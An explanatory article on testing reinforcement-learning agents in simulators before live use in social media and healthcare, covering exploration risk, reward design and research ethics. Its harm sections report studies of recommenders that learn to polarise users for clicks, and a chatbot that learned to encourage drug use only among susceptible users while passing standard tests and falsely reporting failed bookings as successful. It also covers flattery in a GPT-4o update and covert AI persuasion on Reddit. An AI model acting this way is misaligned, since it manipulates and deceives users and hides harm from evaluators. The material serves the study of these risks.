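# Testing reinforcement-learning agents in simulators before live use in social media and healthcare

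## Reinforcement learning, live learning and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its later choices to get higher scores. The method became famous through games such as Go and Atari video games. Developers have since applied it to decisions about people, such as which video to show next in a social media feed or when a health app should send a message.

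When a program learns by interacting with patients or users, they bear the consequences of its mistakes, whereas a bad move in a game harms no one. Developers therefore often build a simulator, a program that stands in for the patients or users and returns a response to each action, so that the early mistakes happen there. How much testing in a simulator can establish depends on how the program learns and on what the developers take from the simulator for later use.

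### How an agent learns

The agent is the program that chooses actions. At each decision it reads the state (the information it has about the person and the situation), takes an action and receives a reward, the number it learns to increase. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it learns by changing that rule. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, as set out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), assumes that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. A state made up of a few phone sensor readings seldom meets that condition.

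*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for ADAPT, a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the agent chooses one of two actions, to send the patient an app reminder to be active or to send nothing. The state includes recent step counts, an estimate of how the patient feels about exercise, and signs of whether they still use the app. The reward comes from a weekly questionnaire on how the patient feels about being active. Each score therefore covers twelve decisions, and the agent has to work out which of them contributed to it.

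*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Pinterest, describes a recommender that chooses videos for a feed. The state is a numerical summary of the user's interests, plus the last several videos shown and the user's reaction to each. The action is the next video, chosen from a catalogue of about 100 million. The reward can combine several reactions, but the experiments used only the predicted chance that the user saves the video.

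Both agents have to weigh rewards now against rewards later, and a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, written γ, sets the exchange rate. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that video A has a 10% chance of a save, after which the user leaves. Video B has an 8% chance, and keeps the user around for one more video that also has an 8% chance. A recommender that looks only at the next reaction shows A. Pinterest's agent used γ = 0.75, at which B is worth 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.14 against 0.10 for A, so the agent would show B.

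In the health example, the discount factor γ determines whether the agent can learn to account for annoying people. A reminder may get someone walking today but also make the app a little more tiresome, and in the model that Liu and colleagues use, the second effect takes an extra week to show up in the questionnaire. A score three weeks later counts for 73% of its value if γ is 0.9 per week, but only 12.5% if γ is 0.5. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give a rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten weeks when γ is 0.9 and two weeks when it is 0.5.

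A longer horizon makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn slow, faint effects from noisy data. Many health trials instead use a contextual bandit, a simple method that learns which action gives the best immediate reward in each situation. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) calls contextual bandits the most common online method in digital-health trials, and describes one that picks app notifications about salt for people with high blood pressure. A bandit can learn from much less data, but because it optimizes only immediate reward, it can't account for the harm from a reminder that works today and drives the person away next month.

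The last basic idea is exploration, which means taking actions of uncertain value to learn their effects. An agent that always picks the action that looks best so far may never learn that another works better. ADAPT keeps the probability of sending a reminder between 10% and 90% whenever the person is available, so the agent still sends one about one time in ten when its estimates all point against it. This does little harm when the action is a walking suggestion, but it is much harder to defend for a drug dose. Gazi and colleagues note that even exploration that looks harmless can burden people until they delete the app.

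### Learning live, from records, or in a simulator

The experience an agent learns from can come from three places, and each has a different bill.

In online learning the agent learns from people while it treats or serves them. Its data are current and come from the right people, and it can try the actions whose effects are most uncertain. But the data arrive slowly. An ADAPT participant supplies at most 432 decisions and 36 weekly scores over the 36 weeks, and some of those scores will be missing because people skip surveys. The first people the agent treats or serves bear most of the risk because, as Gazi and colleagues point out, agents with good long-run guarantees can still do very badly early on, when data are scarce.

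Offline learning uses only stored records of what happened under an earlier policy, such as clinicians' past decisions or last month's feed. Training exposes nobody to new risk and can finish within hours. However, the agent can't try actions that the old policy never took. If the old policy never sent reminders in the evening, the records contain no evidence about evening reminders, and a cautious developer has to keep the new policy close to the old one. Offline learning also only postpones the risk to people, because the new policy is still untested on them when it first goes live.

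A simulator lets an agent explore freely. Liu and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials of 75 participants for each candidate agent in each of three versions of their simulator. The trials for one candidate in one version covered 540,000 participant-weeks, or about ten thousand participant-years, without sending real people any unwanted notifications. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained their feed agent in two days on eight graphics processors.

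Building a simulator takes data and labour up front. The Pinterest simulator is based on 700 million logged sessions from more than 80 million users, and the ADAPT simulator on 28 people from an earlier twelve-week trial. Both simulate people using only these records and their designers' assumptions, so their output is a guess wherever the records have no data. An offline learner has the same problem when it goes beyond its records, but the problem is easier to overlook in a simulator because the program always produces a result.

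### Two roles for a simulator

Developers use simulators for two different purposes, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) describes proposing to start a wireless-network project with a simulator. A collaborator objected that modelling how the radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of a near-perfect copy of the network for training the final policy, while Jiang wanted a crude simulator to test whether their method worked at all.

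Jiang calls the copy a "digital twin" and the sandbox a "vibe simulator". The plainer names here are replica simulator and test-bed simulator.

| | Replica simulator | Test-bed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy it needs | Close to a one-to-one copy | Enough to capture the main dynamics |
| What developers carry into the real system | The trained policy | The learning method and the procedure around it |
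| Data that train the final policy | Simulated | Real |
| Real-world limits on collecting data | Developers can ignore them | Developers must reproduce them in the simulator |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the real trial will allow two decisions a day and some surveys will be missing, a simulator that allows a million decisions with perfect feedback tests a method that nobody will be able to use in that trial. ADAPT's simulator copies the decision schedule and the missing surveys, though Liu and colleagues say it doesn't fully reproduce data that arrive late.

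In ADAPT, the simulator served as a test bed for agent designs. Simulated agents with γ = 0.9 beat those with γ = 0.5, but the standard agent with γ = 0.9 did no better than a coin flip between sending and not sending. The only design that did better than the coin flip split the weekly score among the twelve decisions and also rewarded the agent when people seemed to find the app more useful. Its advantage was small unless the simulated reminders had a strong effect. Liu and colleagues chose that design for the trial but did not carry over the policies learned in simulation. Each live participant's agent starts from estimates fitted to the earlier trial's real data and then learns from that participant.

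The simulator results are better evidence against the designs that lost than for the one that won. Jiang similarly argues that success in a test-bed guarantees nothing, but that a test-bed can rule out options that had no chance of working. This is valuable when a round of clinical data collection takes months and, by Jiang's account, students often need weeks or months of attempts before a standard algorithm first works on a new problem.

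A replica has to meet a much higher standard, because its errors carry over into the policy used with people. Jiang doubts that developers can build accurate enough replicas where human psychology or biology is involved, and expects none in the foreseeable future for the problems Jiang studies. Jiang offers no measurements in the post and admits to some "armchair theorizing", but Gazi and colleagues give reasons for similar doubt. Their example of a success is an agent that trained entirely in simulation and learned to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, where the rules and physics stayed the same from one race to the next. People, by contrast, differ from one another and change over time, and the phones and apps through which an agent reaches them change too.

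The Pinterest agent is a partial counterexample, since Ben Ayed and colleagues tested their simulator-trained policy on 40 million people in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system. In the simulator, the new policy had raised the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 9.1% over the old ranking method, and saves by 4.8%. With real users, the increases were 15.81% and 3.69%. This difference between performance in the simulator and performance with real people is called the simulation gap. The simulator correctly predicted that both measures would rise, but not by how much. That was good enough for a video feed that would then be tested live, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a dose. Pinterest also had hundreds of millions of sessions to learn from and a reaction within seconds of each action, and hardly any health project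 has either.

Jiang mentions the use of large language models to imitate human users, which could shift the boundary. Gazi and colleagues connect the term "digital twin" with simulators that developers update after each live trial and use to choose the next learning algorithm. Under Jiang's scheme, such a simulator is a test-bed. A simulator's label therefore doesn't reliably show its role, but readers can check whether the policy trained in it goes live.

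### What comes before live use

The simplest argument for simulators is that agents should never be allowed to learn on real people or systems. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *OpenApps*, where they call the risks of training directly on live systems unacceptable, but they are writing about agents that operate apps and might leak private data or buy things by accident.

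Reinforcement-learning agents already learn from live users in social media feeds and health messaging. The Chinese video company Kuaishou trains a recommender on live user feedback, and by August 2025 that system handled a quarter of the traffic, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). In health trials, agents have chosen daily text messages for adults who agreed to take part, and the worst they could do was choose a bad one. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports that such messages helped people with diabetes take their medication more reliably. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 1,121 participants that found no significant difference in depression or anxiety between the agent's messages, random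 messages and mood questions alone.

So the practical question is what has to come before live use, given what the agent is able to do to people. The usual order is:

1. **Past records.** Developers study what happened under the old policy and estimate how a new one would have done.
2. **Simulator.** They train agents, or compare ways of training them, on simulated people.
3. **Shadow mode.** The agent runs on real cases, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care or feed.
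4. **Small live test.** A limited group meets the agent's choices, usually alongside a comparison group.
5. **Wider release.** The agent reaches everyone it is meant for, and developers keep watching it.

Real projects skip steps and go through the cycle more than once. Gazi and colleagues describe how HeartSteps, a walking app, was first tested on people without a learning agent. The app randomised whether to send a suggestion, with fixed 60–40 odds, which gave the researchers clean data on the suggestions' effects. From these data they chose what information the agent should use, set its starting estimates and built simulators for comparing designs. The agent that then learned live was a contextual bandit with an added estimate of later effects taken from the first trial. By that time the participants had also changed, from sedentary adults in the Midwest to people with high blood pressure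 in the Northwest, so the researchers could not assume that the earlier data applied to the new participants.

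## How a learning agent can harm patients and users

A learning agent can hurt people even when its code has no bugs. It may try a dangerous action to learn from it, or pursue a reward that leaves out something people care about. The damage may appear only weeks later, and when one policy serves many people, a bad update reaches all of them. These harms can occur in a clinic or a social media feed, but their severity and the number of people affected differ greatly between the two settings.

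### Exploration

Suppose a video app has one million users, shows each of them 50 recommendations a day and picks 1% of these at random so that the agent can learn. The app then makes

1,000,000 × 50 × 0.01 = 500,000

random recommendations a day, none of which anyone has tested on the person who sees it. For any one user this is a stray video every two days, which they can skip in a second. But if one random video in 10,000 seriously distresses the viewer, exploration still distresses 50 people a day. Developers can cut that number cheaply by drawing the random videos from a pool that moderators have already screened.

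On a hospital ward, the same 1% exploration rate would be intolerable. With 200 patients and six dosing decisions a day for each, the agent would give 12 random doses a day. If one random dose in a hundred is fatal, the agent would kill someone about every eight days, and even the first random dose could be fatal. These figures are invented, but they show that risk depends far more on the worst action the agent can pick than on how often it explores.

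The calculation for the video app assumes that a random video stops affecting the user once they scroll past it. A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms casts doubt on this. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its registered users, the platform raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until one clip had appeared in the user's feed. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

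Fewer than one in five people in the campaign group saw a clip, but the group as a whole spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night during the campaign, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When these users responded to the clips, the recommender learned from this and changed their feeds. For weeks afterwards, games and sports made up a larger share of the group's feeds, while news and books made up a smaller share.

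Because the platform assigned users at random, the rise in late-night use is hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. The recommender would also have changed the feed if the clips had worked as advertising and made people want more entertainment, though Luo and colleagues considered this and favour the learning explanation. The system they describe ranks videos by predicted reactions and keeps updating from user behaviour, but it may not be a reinforcement-learning agent. A reinforcement-learning agent that runs a feed would also keep learning from user behaviour, and in this study at most one boosted clip per person was enough to set off effects that lasted two months.

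### Rewards that leave something out

A learning agent has no incentive to avoid harm that its reward doesn't measure. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026), a proposal for safer therapy apps, simulates a depression app whose agent is rewarded when the patient completes the day's exercise. Completion is quicker to measure than recovery, which takes months, but an agent could raise completion by choosing exercises too easy to help. Similarly, a social media agent rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing posts that make people angry or keep them awake at night.

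The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn rewards for cleaning them up. Similarly, a recommender could change its users to make them easier to please. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups used simulations to test whether agents would learn to do this.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls it "user tampering" when an agent manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations to get more engagement later. The paper starts from a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. In the route that designers intend, a recommendation influences what the user clicks, the clicks become part of the state, and the state determines the reward.

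But clicks also depend on opinions that the agent never observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob has friends in the cover photos. The agent's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. And since reading can change opinions, the diagram needs a second route:

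recommendation → later opinions → later clicks → later reward

If some opinions produce more clicks than others, an agent that plans ahead can gain by changing users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this possibility from actual tampering. By their definition, an agent exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change opinions. Developers can't remove that influence on a real platform, but in a simulator they can remove it, retrain the agent and compare the two policies.

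In their own simulation, an agent made 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each post came from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each click earned a reward of 1. The five simulated users started with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
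| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the simulator multiplied the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. It changed right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts in the same way when they saw left-wing posts. The agent observed only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

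The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose its simplest form because it provably converges on the best policy. They set the discount factor to 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones.

With left-wing users, the agent learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session it showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the clicks indicated what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist it recommended what the centrist already liked, because no recommendation in this simulator could change a centrist's opinions.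 The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained agent on simulated users that were not part of its training.

A rough calculation shows why this strategy increases clicks. Suppose the random factor is always 1.2, a value invented for illustration. Four right-wing posts then raise the strong left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% ceiling. The agent loses about 1.2 clicks on those four posts, since each has a 10% chance of a click instead of 40%. It then gains 0.35 clicks on each of the other 26 posts, or about nine in total. A contextual bandit would not give up the early clicks for this later gain. The long horizon that lets a health agent learn that reminders become tiresome also lets a feed agent learn that polarising people increases clicks.

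The study's main limitation is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the possibility of shifting opinions into the simulated users. They took the idea from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media often increased polarisation, but simplified it heavily. Their result is good evidence that an agent will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not of how strong the effect is in real people.

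Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their agent with a policy that recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck to the source with the best record. This policy earned similar rewards, so they conclude that an agent can score well without exploiting tampering. But about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so this policy also polarised people, though by accident.

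### Agents that shift their own user population

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that making the agent short-sighted is an unreliable fix. They studied changes that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate at predicting clicks either by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

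Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With 20 copies, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The selection could favour copies whose earlier choices had made their users more predictable, even though no copy planned ahead.

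As in the tampering study, the researchers had built the shift into the environment, so the finding is about how a training method can exploit it. In practice, a company makes a similar selection by hand when it tests many versions of a short-sighted agent and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the copies among separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but failed in the news service.

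In earlier research, patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. An agent that gave them less care based on those records would take away the treatment that had protected them. Learning from hospital records can also produce sepsis policies that undertreat the sickest patients.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

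Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before it goes live. They train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer a user's preferences and predict how they will change. A developer can then use the network as a simulated user to estimate how a new policy would shift people's preferences.

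Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the preferences people started with and the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items. The penalised agent maximises ordinary engagement plus two other scores, which measure how much people would have liked the same items with each set of reference preferences. An agent that changes people to suit its recommendations does well on engagement but badly on the other two scores.

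The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Agent | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the agent that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by people's original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few platforms would agree.

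These agents had trained directly on the "true" simulated users, which no real developer could do. The researchers therefore also trained agents on the neural-network simulator and used the same network to score them. It gave the unpenalised agent a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, and the penalised agent 15.15, when the true total was 15.52. So the simulator ranked the two agents correctly but gave the manipulative one about twice its true score, probably because manipulation moved users into states that the logs hardly covered.

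Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions that give an agent an incentive to manipulate users, and that real preferences are more complicated. Real people may also resist manipulation. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who cut their use of a platform to limit the drift in their own opinions. An agent trained on simulated users who never do this may overestimate the reward from manipulation.

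### Manipulation learned from user feedback

The same problem arises when chatbot developers train a language model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, this way, using simulated users whose ratings came from other language models. In their health setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to act on it. The chatbot's advice was almost entirely sound at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

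The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while the other 98% still received appropriate advice. In an app with one million users, 2% is 20,000 people, but a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of missing all of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

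The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Filtering the data stopped this, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

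The experiment by Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies, which is plausible. But the experiment can't establish how large that minority is or how easily a chatbot could identify its members. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reported that misaligned behaviour also emerges when language models compete for audiences, but those audiences were simulated too.

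### Delayed and irreversible effects

A policy can look good at first and harm patients later. In Rim's simulation, 100 virtual patients with depression used a therapy app for 56 days. One policy always chose whatever had historically led to the best final result, regardless of how the patient was doing that day. The patients' average mood rose quickly, then crashed in the later weeks. A trial that ended during the early gains would have favoured this policy. Rim had programmed the simulator with a small chance of a sharp drop in mood when sessions were too frequent or too intense, and calls the results strictly illustrative.

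In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching in the other direction had little effect, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study.

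Part of the reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. This could also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which tested only switching the algorithm off, found no political effects. Turning off an agent after a live test may therefore not undo its effects on users.

A second experiment on X changed the order of posts directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that showed consenting participants more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility for a week. Seeing more of these posts made the 1,256 American users more hostile to the opposing party, and seeing fewer made them less hostile. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*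 reports that the shift was about as large as three years of ordinary change in the United States.

Both experiments support the assumption Kasirzadeh and Evans had to make, that recommendations affect users' opinions, but neither provides evidence that an agent has learned to use this effect to earn more reward.

### One faulty update reaching everyone

A mistake in a shared policy affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Rim therefore recommends that developers of therapy apps update the prediction model cautiously and offline, to avoid sudden, untested changes during treatment. In the ADAPT trial, each participant has a separate agent, so an error learned from one person's data affects only that person, but an error in the shared starting estimates would still affect everyone.

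Feeds can spread a mistake quickly. The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment has over 400 million daily users, so a campaign for a tenth of its registered users covered at least 40 million accounts before anyone knew whether it would help or harm them.

The best-documented faulty update is OpenAI's April 2025 release of a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health, and that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

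OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. This is the closest real case to the simulations by Williams and colleagues, although OpenAI does not report that the model singled out susceptible users. The release took two days. OpenAI recognised the problem two days later and took about another day to restore the old version.

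Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured flattery and relied on the offline and A/B results. Those results included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A live test can't expose a flawed reward if it uses the same measure of success.

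### What a simulator can and can't reveal

Simulators are good at showing what an agent will do with effects that developers already suspect. Kasirzadeh and Evans built one rule about opposing posts into their simulator, and the agent learned the three-phase strategy by itself. Developers can likewise give 2% of simulated users a weakness, vary its strength, and report the results for those users separately. They can also run the simulation for much longer than any planned trial to look for late crashes. Or they can release a deliberately bad update in the simulator and count how many simulated people it reaches before monitoring detects it.

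A simulator can't reveal an effect that is missing from both its design and its data. Rim's safer policy caused no safety violations, but this means only that the moods of Rim's simulated patients never crossed the thresholds Rim had set. If real patients started lying to the app to stop its questions, the simulation would not have predicted it.

The sleep campaign's effect would have been hard to predict with almost any simulator. The simulator's designers would probably have assumed that a reminder either sends people to bed or does nothing. Fitting the simulated users to real logs might not have helped. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some of the people who wanted them, so the logs contained little evidence of that demand. The simulator would also have needed a working copy of the recommender that kept learning during the test. Only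 a comparison with real users who had not received the campaign showed that the reminders were keeping people up.

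## Consent, fairness and the law on live experiments

The sleep campaign is one reason simulators can't fully replace tests on people. Such tests put participants at risk so that the experimenter can learn, and research ethics has long-standing rules about when this is acceptable. Those rules were written mostly with drug trials in mind, where the treatment stays the same from the first patient to the last. They fit a learning agent less well because it changes what it does during the test.

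### When researchers may put people at risk

A US national commission wrote *The Belmont Report*, published in 1979 by the department now called Health and Human Services (HHS). The report was prompted by abuses including the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to watch the disease progress. The other standard text is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964 and was last revised in 2024. It covers medical research worldwide but is not itself a law.

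The Belmont commission started from three principles and derived a practical requirement from each:

- **Respect for persons** requires informed consent. Researchers must tell people about the procedures, purposes and risks, make sure they understand, and let them refuse or leave without pressure.
- **Beneficence** requires a favourable balance of risk and benefit. The benefit can go to the participant or to society, but the participant's own interests normally carry special weight.
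- **Justice** requires fair selection. Researchers may not pick people for risky studies because they are poor, ill or easy to recruit.

Researchers have to get consent even when the risk is small, and they have to avoid needless risks even if participants have agreed to them. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have a duty to tell them about even low risks.

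The ethical case for simulators comes from the second requirement. The commission wanted researchers to limit risks to those necessary for the study, and to ask whether it needs human subjects at all. The Declaration of Helsinki also calls for adequate laboratory work before research on people. If a week of simulation would have exposed a dosing error, a patient harmed by that error in a live trial faced an unnecessary risk. This argument only covers errors that a simulator can find, so it gives developers no reason to keep simulating once the remaining questions are about how real people respond.

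Selecting subjects fairly matters more than usual when testing a learning agent, because later people benefit from risks that the first ones took. If a company lets a dosing agent learn in a public hospital and then sells it to private clinics, it repeats a pattern that the Belmont Report criticized in nineteenth-century medicine, when poor ward patients served as research subjects and private patients got most of the benefit.

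The commission also separated research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims only to help the person being treated. A learning agent does both in one action. Some of ADAPT's reminders serve mainly to teach the agent, and the patient can't tell which. The commission said an ethics board should review any activity that has any element of research. But this rule is of limited use for social media, because the commission expressly declined to set a policy on "social experimentation" and left the matter to a successor.

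### Consent to an agent that keeps changing

Unlike the consent form for a drug trial, which can state the dose, the form for a learning agent can describe only how the agent learns, because nobody knows in advance what it will do five months into the trial. A person might agree to an app that sends three messages a week at noon, and later find that it sends two every night because it has learned that lonely people answer then.

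One way round this is to ask for consent to limits instead of to a policy. The form would list every action the agent can take, the most messages it can send in a day, the data it uses and who can switch it off. Anything outside those limits would need new consent. Developers can also run the agent on a thousand simulated patients and tell volunteers the range of treatment those patients received. "Most people got three to eight messages a week, and a few got fourteen" is more useful to a volunteer than a description of the algorithm.

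Equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better, is harder to preserve. It makes random assignment fair because nobody gets a treatment that the researchers know to be worse. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that what matters is uncertainty among experts as a group, so a trial can go ahead even if one doctor has a hunch about which treatment is better.

From the first day, an agent has a tentative estimate of which treatment is better, and it is supposed to act on it. Suppose 50 patients have taken one drug and 50 have taken another, with success rates of 70% and 50%. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 19 points, so experts could still reasonably disagree about which drug is better, and it is defensible for the agent to keep trying the second. With 500 patients on each drug and the same success rates, the margin is about 6 points. Every further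 patient given the second drug for exploration then gets the worse treatment, on the evidence so far.

The Declaration of Helsinki tells researchers to consider changing or stopping a study once there is conclusive proof of the outcome. But a study of an agent that updates every night can reach that point between two meetings of the ethics board. The developers therefore have to write the stopping rule in advance, and someone independent has to monitor the results.

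Personalised treatment adds a further difficulty, because experts may be uncertain about an action on average but quite certain about it for one person. For example, they may not know whether walking reminders help cardiac patients in general, but they know that the reminders won't help a patient who had knee surgery yesterday. Developers can handle the obvious cases by removing the actions that no clinician would choose in each state, so that the agent randomises only among the rest.

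### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Two live experiments on social media show what happens when consent is missing. Neither tested a reinforcement-learning agent.

In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users. Within weeks, the journal that published the study attached a warning by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

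The experiment ran for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock used software that counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's ID, of disappearing each time the feed loaded. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and each group had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. They measured the proportion of positive and negative words in what users then wrote.

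Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower and the share of positive words was 0.06 points higher. Participants wrote under 200 words each on average, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five or six people.

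That is a tiny average effect, and word counts are a rough guide to mood. But a few people could have been badly affected without changing the average much. The published design's only entry condition was viewing Facebook in English, so it did not exclude teenagers or people with depression.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Accepting that policy falls well short of the Belmont standard, since users didn't know about the experiment and so couldn't refuse it. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma wrote that the lack of consent and of a way to opt out was concerning, but he didn't retract the paper because Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules.

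Telling people exactly what to expect might have changed how they posted. The Belmont commission had foreseen this problem and allowed researchers to hold back some details if the study couldn't work otherwise, the hidden risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for telling people afterwards. Facebook could have invited users to join a study of the feed and explained the details a week later.

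### AI comments on r/changemyview

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded gives the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly used accounts run by language models to comment on 1,061 posts. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

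For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version used only the post. In the personalised version, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

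| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

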